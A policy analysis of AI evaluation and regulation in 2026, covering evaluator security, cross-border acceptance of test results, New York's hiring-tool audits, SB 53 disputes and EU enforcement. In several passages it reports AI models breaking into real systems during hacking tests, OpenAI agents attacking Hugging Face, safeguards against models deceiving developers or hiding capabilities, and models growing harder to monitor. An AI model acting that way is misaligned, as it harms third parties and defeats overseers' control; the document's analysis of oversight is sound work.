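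Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. According to a description of its practices (METR, 2026), it also sorts non-public information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most sensitive ones.

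Developers can reduce the risk further by keeping the model on their own servers. Charnock and colleagues recommend interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internals without copying its weights, along with temporary accounts and logs of what each evaluator opened. Evaluators can read the most sensitive documents on site. But too many restrictions would undermine the audit, because an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to defend a critical finding when the developer disputes it.

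Outside access can also improve security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But the incidents also support the developers' objection, because all four happened in tests that one outside partner had built, and a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A developer should check an outsider's test environment before running a model in it, as it would its own.

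The cost is mostly staff time. Employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and remove confidential details from reports, often in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms to avoid a long negotiation at the start of each engagement. They also argue that the benefits may exceed the costs, because companies often invite outside evaluators voluntarily. That argument is weak, because companies volunteered only limited access, and deeper access costs more.

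The standard terms could come from AEF-1, Stosz and colleagues' 2025 standard for outside evaluations. It sets "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess what the evaluators are supposed to test. A developer and an evaluator could add the number of days, the version of the model and the right to publish. AEF-1 doesn't specify which tests need which kind of access, so they would have to settle that themselves, perhaps using Charnock and colleagues' levels of access.

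The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer, because neither money nor legal terms will produce many more experts by 2028. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that access has limited use without expertise and tests that others can repeat. Developers and regulators can at least avoid wasting the time of the experts they have. An accounting firm can check dates, approvals and filings, and bring in a specialist for a few days to examine the underlying tests. That leaves specialists most of their time for new models and the claims that would be most dangerous if wrong. A developer should also book specialists months before a release, since a late search would make it hard to rely on the Code's exemption.

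## Get one set of results accepted by several regulators

Qualified evaluators are scarce, so governments waste their time by ordering the same test several times over. A developer can write every filing from one record, but it can't make a regulator rely on results from another country. Only governments can agree to that, and they can do so to four degrees:

| Degree of acceptance | What regulators agree on | Applied to a hacking test | Example from another industry |
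|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared format** | The layout of the report | Brussels and Tokyo get the same form but may want different tests | Common Technical Document for medicines |
| **Shared methods** | How to run and score a test | Both want 20 attempts at the same kind of network, but each may order its own run | OECD test guidelines for chemicals |
| **Acceptance of data** | That a result from abroad is valid | Tokyo relies on the 20 attempts made for Brussels and draws its own conclusion | Mutual Acceptance of Data for chemicals |
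| **Acceptance of the verdict** | That a decision made abroad counts at home | Tokyo allows the model because Brussels found the risk acceptable | Common Criteria for IT security |

Each step down the table saves more work and requires more trust.

### Medicines: one layout, separate decisions

A company that wanted to sell a new medicine in Europe, Japan and the United States used to arrange the same studies in three different ways. The Common Technical Document, which dates from November 2000, gave the three regions a common layout. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021) describes five modules. Module 1 contains the forms and labels that differ by region. The other four cover summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and human trials, and are meant to be the same everywhere. The guideline states that the common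 layout will save significant time but gives no figure, and it doesn't specify which studies a company needs.

Countries outside the scheme still want their own versions of the dossier. Companies usually customise one for each country, according to *Establishing a core dossier for multiple regulatory submissions*, a case study from Latin America. Most of the changes are in the module on manufacturing quality.

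Regulators who read the same trials also reach different conclusions. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that other agencies approved after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did. Of 28 European approvals, 19 relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis. In Australia, 5 of 18 approvals matched the FDA's completely, yet those reviews were no faster than the rest. *New drug submissions in Canada* found five drugs for which the Canadian and European agencies had considered the same information. Europe approved two of the five that the companies withdrew in Canada.

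Such differences can be reasonable. *Digital Innovation in Medicinal Product Regulatory Submission, Review, and Approvals* points out that countries have different health needs and existing treatments, so a drug may be worth its risks in one country but not in another.

### Chemicals: tested once, accepted everywhere

Chemicals regulators go further. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires countries in the system to accept a safety study from any other member if the laboratory used the system's test methods, of which there are more than 160, and followed Good Laboratory Practice. Those practice rules govern how laboratories plan, record and store their work. Each country still decides which data it needs and how to interpret the results.

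The duty to accept data depends on inspections. Member countries run programmes to monitor their laboratories, and the OECD evaluates the programmes. According to its list of *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*, nobody has to accept data from a country whose programme hasn't passed. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* explains that a regulator who receives a study from a country that has passed doesn't need to re-examine the test protocol, because the members have already agreed on it. The article also defends ring trials, in which several laboratories use a method to test the same substances and see whether they get the same answer.

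OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its chemicals programme saves governments and industry about €310 million a year after costs. About two-thirds of the savings come from pesticides. Companies launch 11 new pesticides a year in an average of 3.5 regions, and testing each pesticide costs €21.5 million. The OECD assumes that without the programme, regulators in each region after the first would reject 35% of the data. Companies would then spend 2.5 × 35% × 11 × €21.5 million, or €207 million, a year on repeated tests.

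The 35% is an estimate from industry surveys, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. The OECD considers the estimate conservative. Even if the true figure were 20%, the saving on pesticides would be €118 million, far more than the €8 million the whole programme costs to run.

Good data can still be irrelevant to a regulator's question. *Critical appraisal of the European Commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing* warns that following an OECD guideline doesn't guarantee that regulators will use a result, because they judge the result's relevance for each substance.

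### Medical devices: one audit for five countries

Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share audits of medical device manufacturers. Under their Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved auditing organisation visits each manufacturer every year. It checks how the company controls design, production and complaints against the international standard ISO 13485 and the additional rules of each country where the company sells. The FDA accepts the reports in place of its own routine inspections, and Canada has required most manufacturers to take part since 2019.

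One visit can therefore replace as many as five. But each regulator still decides whether to allow a device on the market, and the FDA still sends its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. The EU has taken part only as an observer, so a company that also sells there may need another audit.

This approach would suit compliance audits of AI developers better than tests of their models. An auditor could check a developer's logs, approvals and published documents once, for both the yearly audit in Illinois and the outside audits that companies have promised the White House.

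### IT security: a certificate that travels

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is a standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. The vendor lists the product's security functions and the threats it should withstand, then pays a licensed laboratory to check those claims. A national authority issues a certificate that about 30 countries recognise, so vendors don't need a new evaluation for each of those governments that wants to buy the product.

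Critics complain that vendors earn the certificates through paperwork. Evaluators spend much of their time on the vendor's documents and check only the claims the vendor has made. Windows 2000 received a certificate in October 2002, at the highest level that other countries then had to recognise. Its claims followed a US government profile based on the assumptions that users were well managed and had no hostile intent, and that any connected computers were under the same management. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Attacks by strangers were outside those assumptions, so the worm didn't make the certificate false, but a buyer who looked only at the level wouldn't have known that such attacks were excluded.

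A certificate covers one version of a product, so after a security update, a customer may have to choose between the certified version and a newer one with fewer known flaws.

In 2014 the member countries limited automatic recognition to evaluations against requirements they write together for a type of product, and to evaluations at the lowest levels of assurance. A certificate for an AI model would have the same weakness if the developer could choose the claims. A claim that a model "passed its hacking evaluation" could be based on 20 attempts of one million tokens each, or on hundreds of attempts with no practical token limit.

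### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Chemicals regulators can accept each other's data because their test methods remain useful for years. The OECD amends its guidelines almost every year, but changes only a few methods at a time. New methods can take much longer to introduce. In 1996, the US Congress ordered a new set of tests for hormone-like chemicals, to be ready by 2000. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues complained in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2008) that the old tests were still in use.

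AI tests become outdated much faster, as ExploitBench did when GPT-6 Astra got full marks. If governments took two years to agree on a hacking test and models mastered it in one, the standard would be useless before it took effect. Governments should instead agree on things that change more slowly, such as how evaluators show that a test is still hard enough, how they check the grading, and what they report about elicitation.

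AI evaluation also doesn't meet the condition that laboratories be inspected. Regulators introduced Good Laboratory Practice after a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test, a large American testing company. Myers and colleagues write that the US Environmental Protection Agency told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the company's tests, and that the fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States. No government carries out comparable inspections of AI evaluators. The AEF-1 standard for outside evaluators is voluntary, and Christoph has called for an accreditation scheme that a new evaluator could complete within six months.

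Developers could adopt some of the laboratory rules without waiting for inspectors. Under Good Laboratory Practice, the director of a study signs a plan before the work begins. Departures from the plan are recorded as "amendments" if they are intended and "deviations" if they are not. If a team kept running batches of jailbreak tests until no jailbreak in a batch succeeded, it would have to record each extra batch as an amendment, and a foreign regulator would see how the team got its result.

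Regulators in all these schemes also keep some decisions for themselves. AI regulators could easily do the same, at least when they accept test data. A regulator could accept that a model took over a network in 3 of 10 attempts and still disagree with the developer about whether the risk is acceptable. Acceptance matters little in the three US states, where the laws let developers choose their own tests and no official has to approve the results. It matters more to the EU's AI Office, which can run its own evaluations, and to any government that introduces compulsory testing later.

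Another advantage of chemicals is that a substance is the same in Tokyo as in Paris. The same model name may refer to different configurations from one week to the next, as Ristea and Mavroudis found with OpenAI's models, and a company may use different filters in different countries. A regulator that accepts a result from abroad therefore needs proof that its citizens will get the version the evaluators tested.

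For now, regulators can realistically adopt a shared format and accept data from well-understood tests of a frozen model, but not another country's verdict, because they haven't agreed on how much risk is too much.

### What exists for AI in late 2026

Ten governments work together on testing in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

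Its members have tested models together three times, starting in November 2024. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports.

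The exercises are the closest thing AI has to ring trials. Suppose three institutes give the same frozen model 100 hacking tasks, and it solves 31, 35 and 60 of them. The margin of error for each score is about 10 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap between 31 and 35 but not the score of 60. The institutes would then look for a difference in prompts, tools or computing time. Until they found it, a regulator would have no reason to accept one institute's score in place of another's. But the network designed these exercises to improve its methods, not to approve models, and no regulator has to accept the results.

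By February 2026 the network's members had agreed on some general principles, such as setting clear objectives and reporting uncertainty. They hadn't agreed on how flexible a report template should be, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, even though a shared template is the easiest degree of acceptance to achieve. The US takes part with some reserve. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

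The first detailed guidance followed in July, in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It separates how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them. Scoring should always be the same, because otherwise evaluators can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the graders. Prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Evaluators should record every prompt change and its effect on the score, and compare automatic grades with human judgments on a representative sample. This approach suits AI better than the fixed protocols that chemists use.

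The guidance covers few of the core tests that a frontier developer needs. It applies to a set of virology questions that software can grade, but not to jailbreak tests, tests of how a model tends to behave, or trials that measure how much a model helps people. It also leaves out agents, although many of its practices would suit an exercise in which an agent tries to take over a network. The members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and disagree about the danger.

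Formal standards are even further from covering frontier models. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. In February, Christoph reported that they aimed to publish these standards by late 2026. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certificate doesn't show what any particular model can do.

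Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, proposed a body of independent experts to write standards for testing frontier models in the EU. It would update them about once a year, approve outside evaluators, and audit tests by developers and by the AI Office itself. The standards would promote four qualities:

- internal validity, meaning that the result is correct for the test setting;
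- external validity, meaning that it also holds outside that setting;
- reproducibility, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results;
- portability, meaning that other organisations can easily run the test on their own equipment.

The EU's Code of Practice now requires reproducibility and both kinds of validity, as NAAIMES notes. It doesn't require portability, which governments need most if they want to share tests. The task force is still only a proposal. The Code has a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, but its job is to help companies apply the Code consistently.

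| Measure | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Network guidance on automated tests** | Agreed in July 2026, voluntary | Mainly capability tests that software can grade |
| **Network guidance on agents** | Planned | Models that carry out tasks with tools |
| **CEN-CENELEC standards** | Publication planned for late 2026 | High-risk systems |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Published in 2023, voluntary | Management of AI within an organisation |
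| **EU task force on evaluation standards** | Proposed in 2024 | Tests of frontier models, and the people who run them |

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the British government's AISI offers to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. It says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

### One blind spot for everyone

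If several regulators rely on the same test, they all miss the risks it fails to detect. Myers and colleagues argue that this happened with bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that can act like the hormone oestrogen. American and European regulators both declared it safe at current levels of exposure, relying mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice. They gave much less weight to hundreds of academic studies, many of which had found harm at low doses.

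One of the favoured studies used a strain of rat that responds to a synthetic oestrogen only at doses more than 100 times those in contraceptive pills. That strain would be unlikely to react to a small dose of a weaker chemical. The laboratory had kept its records properly, but Good Laboratory Practice doesn't require a sensitive test.

Tyl (2009), who had directed some of the criticised studies, objected in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that Myers and colleagues hadn't considered the different roles of exploratory research and studies that follow official guidelines. The duty to accept compliant studies never prevented regulators from considering others, and the European agency later changed its position. In 2023 it cut the daily intake it considers tolerable by a factor of about 20,000.

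The risk is at least as great for AI. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If four regulators rely on that test, there is a 30% chance that all of them miss it. If they used four equally good tests that failed independently, the chance of all four missing it would be 0.3^4, or less than 1%. Real tests have similar designs and weaknesses, so the true figure would be between the two. Paskov and colleagues also warn that official standards could create a false sense of security and discourage evaluators from trying new methods.

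Christoph replies that regulators can share a reporting format and still use different methods. That answers the objection only for the first degree of acceptance. A common format means a company doesn't have to rewrite its results, but the OECD's large savings come from not repeating tests, which requires regulators to rely on the same data. Even a shared format can cause a blind spot if it has boxes only for known hazards, so it should include space for unexpected findings and the test's known limitations.

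Regulators could accept shared data and use some of the time they save to run different tests. If four regulators would each need 40 staff days to repeat a hacking test, relying on one good result would save 160 days. Two of them could then spend 40 days each on tests of their own design, perhaps one with a different kind of network and one in which a human directs the model. The group would still save 80 days, and the two new tests might find something the shared test missed.

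## What compulsory tests and audits have produced so far

Sharing results between regulators is useful only if the tests are informative, and most compulsory tests of AI are too new to judge. The longest record comes from New York City, which has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The laws on frontier AI have so far led mainly to disputes, requests for information and one lawsuit.

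### The impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

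The auditor has to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of women and 60% of men, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool without breaking that law.

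The ratio doesn't show whether the tool predicts job performance. A tool that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to 1 but be useless to the employer. A ratio of 0.67 is also hard to interpret, because the men may have been better qualified, or the tool may have penalised something irrelevant that is more common among women, such as a career break.

For scoring tools, the median may also be the wrong cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

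In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Three-quarters of the audit reports used data from real applicants, but the data was often pooled from several employers, so an employer could rely on an audit with little or none of its own data. Another 16% used test data, which the city allows when there are too few real records. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. About half of any group's random scores will be above the median, so the ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is.

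Missing data are a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. The city's worked example gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84 but leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues made the same extreme assumptions about the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

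Even without these adjustments, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't show that half the tools discriminate, because an audit with many ratios can include a low one by chance. The city's example contains 23 ratios, three of which equal 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, 46% of such audits would include at least one low ratio. The example's only low ratio, 0.79 for Native American women, is based on 17 applicants and would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such chance results but can hide discrimination against small groups.

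### Employers that publish nothing

Most employers don't seem to have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

The 373 employers for which the students found no audit report didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use the tools the law covers, and 124 of the 391 had no job open in the city at the time. Others may have posted a report where the students couldn't find it, or may still have been looking for an auditor. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law.

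The law's definition of a hiring tool adds to the uncertainty. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and references 30% each, the law covers the tool. If the employer then raises the interview to 40% and cuts references to 20%, the law may no longer cover it, although the tool and its scores are the same. Job applicants can't see these weights. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

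Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result secret. A low ratio doesn't violate Local Law 144, but an applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination suit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for failing to comply at $547,500 a year, and a suit could cost far more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may help explain why only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8.

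### The Comptroller's audit

The city relies mainly on complaints to find violations. The New York State Comptroller audited the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

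The agency reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. Nobody has confirmed that these were violations, but the gap suggests that the agency didn't look very closely. It didn't use its own workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. The agency also couldn't catch employers that had ignored the law, because it reviewed only companies that had published something.

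The agency replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out such audits, say it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential problems fully. Waiting for complaints is unlikely to work well, since few applicants would know that a tool had rejected them.

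### Developers that interpret their own frameworks

California's SB 53 also gives developers wide discretion, because each one writes the safety framework it has to follow. The law had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first model the company treated as having "High" hacking ability at launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

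The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a model without the special safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The safeguards were meant to protect against a model deceiving its developer or hiding what it could do.

OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

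OpenAI may have always intended this interpretation of its framework, but it published the clarification when it released the model. If a developer can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on launch day, the framework hardly constrains it. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons.

OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure whether a model can work independently for long periods, so it relied on proxy tests and expert judgment. It accepted these imperfect tests as evidence that the model lacked the ability, whereas it assumed that the model might be capable of hacking because it couldn't rule that out. Applying the more cautious rule to both abilities would probably have triggered the safeguards.

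The safeguards came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misaligned models in large-scale internal use (Fortune, 2026).

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Midas Project's case against several developers, including Google. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

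Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was therefore covered by that model's evaluations. It later said that further tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. The benchmark scores don't settle this, because Deep Think uses more computing per answer than the ordinary model. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer. Google's further tests may have met its promise, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing them.

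Precise thresholds don't prevent such disputes. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Like the employers in New York, xAI decided for itself that the rule didn't cover its product, arguing that the model was designed for coding.

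Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, as saying that the company's earlier, binding commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But a developer has a strong incentive to conclude that a model is below a threshold if crossing it would require the developer to slow down.

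### The EU's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler says the Office had previously been very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful, because employees may know about a failed test that never appeared in a Model Report.

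The Office has few people to check what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as computing use and test results.

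The first major cases concern the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU AI Office requested information because the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission later asked for more, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

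The European Commission said that by early December it had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and was still assessing their replies. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

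The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it applies to a model that escapes during a test (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers all testing before release, the Office might be able to punish a developer for a poor Model Report but not for a test in which its model attacked real companies.

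The answer would affect other developers too. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a hacking test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

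SB 53 is an awkward basis for that allegation because it doesn't set a standard for safeguards. To win, the state would have to show something more specific, such as that OpenAI had broken a promise in its framework or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Either could be a violation even though the break-in wasn't a catastrophe.

Other state laws may suit the allegation better. When Attorney General Rob Bonta opened his investigation in September, he said he was watching whether AI companies complied with laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) cites Politico for this account. OpenAI had made binding security commitments to Bonta when it restructured in 2025, including a committee to review the safety and security of each model.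 A developer therefore can't assume that following its SB 53 framework will protect it from every claim by the state.

### Weak enforcement, loose definitions and poor tests

These cases need different remedies. Suppose 100 employers in New York use hiring tools, 30 accept that Local Law 144 covers them, and 10 publish audits. Enforcing the law against those 30 would produce 20 more audits, and a broader definition could produce another 70. But if the auditors used random scores, even 100 audits would not show the city whether the tools were biased.

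| Case | Better enforcement | Clearer definition | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local Law 144** | Inspect employers that publish nothing | Cover every tool that scores or ranks candidates, whatever weight the employer gives it | Use real applicants and the employer's own cut-off, and check whether scores predict performance |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | Have a regulator rule on what the framework required | State before release exactly what triggers the safeguards | Develop a reliable measure of long-range autonomy |
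| **Gemini 3 Deep Think** | Let a regulator see the further tests | Say how large an improvement requires new evaluations | Compare the update with the previous version of the same mode |
| **Break-ins during tests** | Complete the investigations | Decide whether the research exemption covers tests before release | Check that the test environment can contain the model |

Null compliance should be less of a problem for the frontier laws. Only a few companies train models large enough to be covered, and coverage depends mainly on computation and revenue, which a regulator can ask about and try to verify. A developer has far more freedom in interpreting its own framework. A regulator could reduce that freedom by asking each developer to list every threshold and safeguard in its framework before a release and explain why any of them don't apply. OpenAI would then have had to defend its reading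 of the autonomy condition before customers could use GPT-5.3-Codex.

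## Judge whether compliance is displacing safety work

If a regulator makes a developer defend every threshold before a release, the person who writes the defence may be one of the few at the company who could otherwise be looking for flaws in the model. Opponents of AI regulation often warn of such displacement, and supporters reply that compliance places almost no burden on developers, but neither side has measured how much displacement occurs.

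### What would prove displacement

A convincing case that compliance is displacing safety work needs records of how safety staff spent their time before and after a rule took effect, and a reason to think the work they dropped would have reduced risk. It also needs a credible estimate of what they would have done without the rule, which is the hardest part.

Whether a law displaces safety work depends on how many safety staff the developer would have hired without it, which time sheets don't record. Suppose a developer has 40 safety staff who spend 5% of their time on compliance, leaving 38 person-years a year for other work. After a new law takes effect, it has 50 safety staff who spend 24% of their time on compliance, which also leaves 38 person-years. If the developer hired the ten extra people because of the law, the law displaced nothing. If it would have hired them anyway because it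 was growing, and compliance would have stayed at 5%, the 50 staff would have done 47.5 person-years of other work, so the law displaced 9.5.

Time sheets can also misclassify safety work. An engineer who discovers an untested safeguard while writing a report for a regulator has done safety work, even if they log the hours as compliance.

Researchers could estimate what would have happened without a law by comparing teams inside one company. If a law covers biological weapons but not manipulation, and only the biology team stops fixing flaws when the law takes effect, the law is a likely cause. This may be easier than comparing developers on either side of a legal threshold, such as California's $500 million in revenue, because only a few companies train frontier models and they differ in many other ways. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so a developer that starts keeping time records in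 January 2027 will have a year's baseline.

Managers can also ask anyone who complains that compliance is displacing safety work to name the project that stopped, the people who left it, and the flaw it was meant to find or fix. Those details make the complaint much easier to check, though they don't prove it.

### Cost estimates and other substitutes

No developer, regulator or researcher appears to have published time records or a survey of safety staff that could show whether compliance is displacing safety work. Most of the available figures are estimates of what compliance would cost, made by supporters or opponents of the rules.

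The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of compliance at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The nonprofit was campaigning for strict rules and analysed a draft of the AI Act. The lowest percentage is for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, at a total investment of about €2 billion. The analysis assumed that a developer would need five more people, including two red-teaming specialists, for just over five months to do the internal evaluations.

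Even if the estimate is right, a small share of the budget can be a large share of the specialists' time. Two red-teamers working for 5.33 months each adds up to 10.7 person-months. If a developer has 20 such specialists and releases four such models a year, this work would take about 18% of their time. The Future Society avoided this problem by assuming that the five people would be additional to the company's existing red team, so displacement depends on whether the company can hire them.

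Opponents' estimates are no more reliable. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. Their estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly half to one and a half full-time jobs, and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. The bill then required yearly outside audits, but the final law does not. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compared the official estimate for a California rule on risk assessments, 120 hours in the first year, with two chatbots' estimates of 400 to 580. AEI calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable".

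Counting publications doesn't help much either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the share of AI companies' published research that concerns safety, but its author warns that this share has a "dubious" connection to what the companies do. A company might publish less because its researchers are busy with filings, because they are building safeguards that nobody writes papers about, or because the company wants to keep its findings secret.

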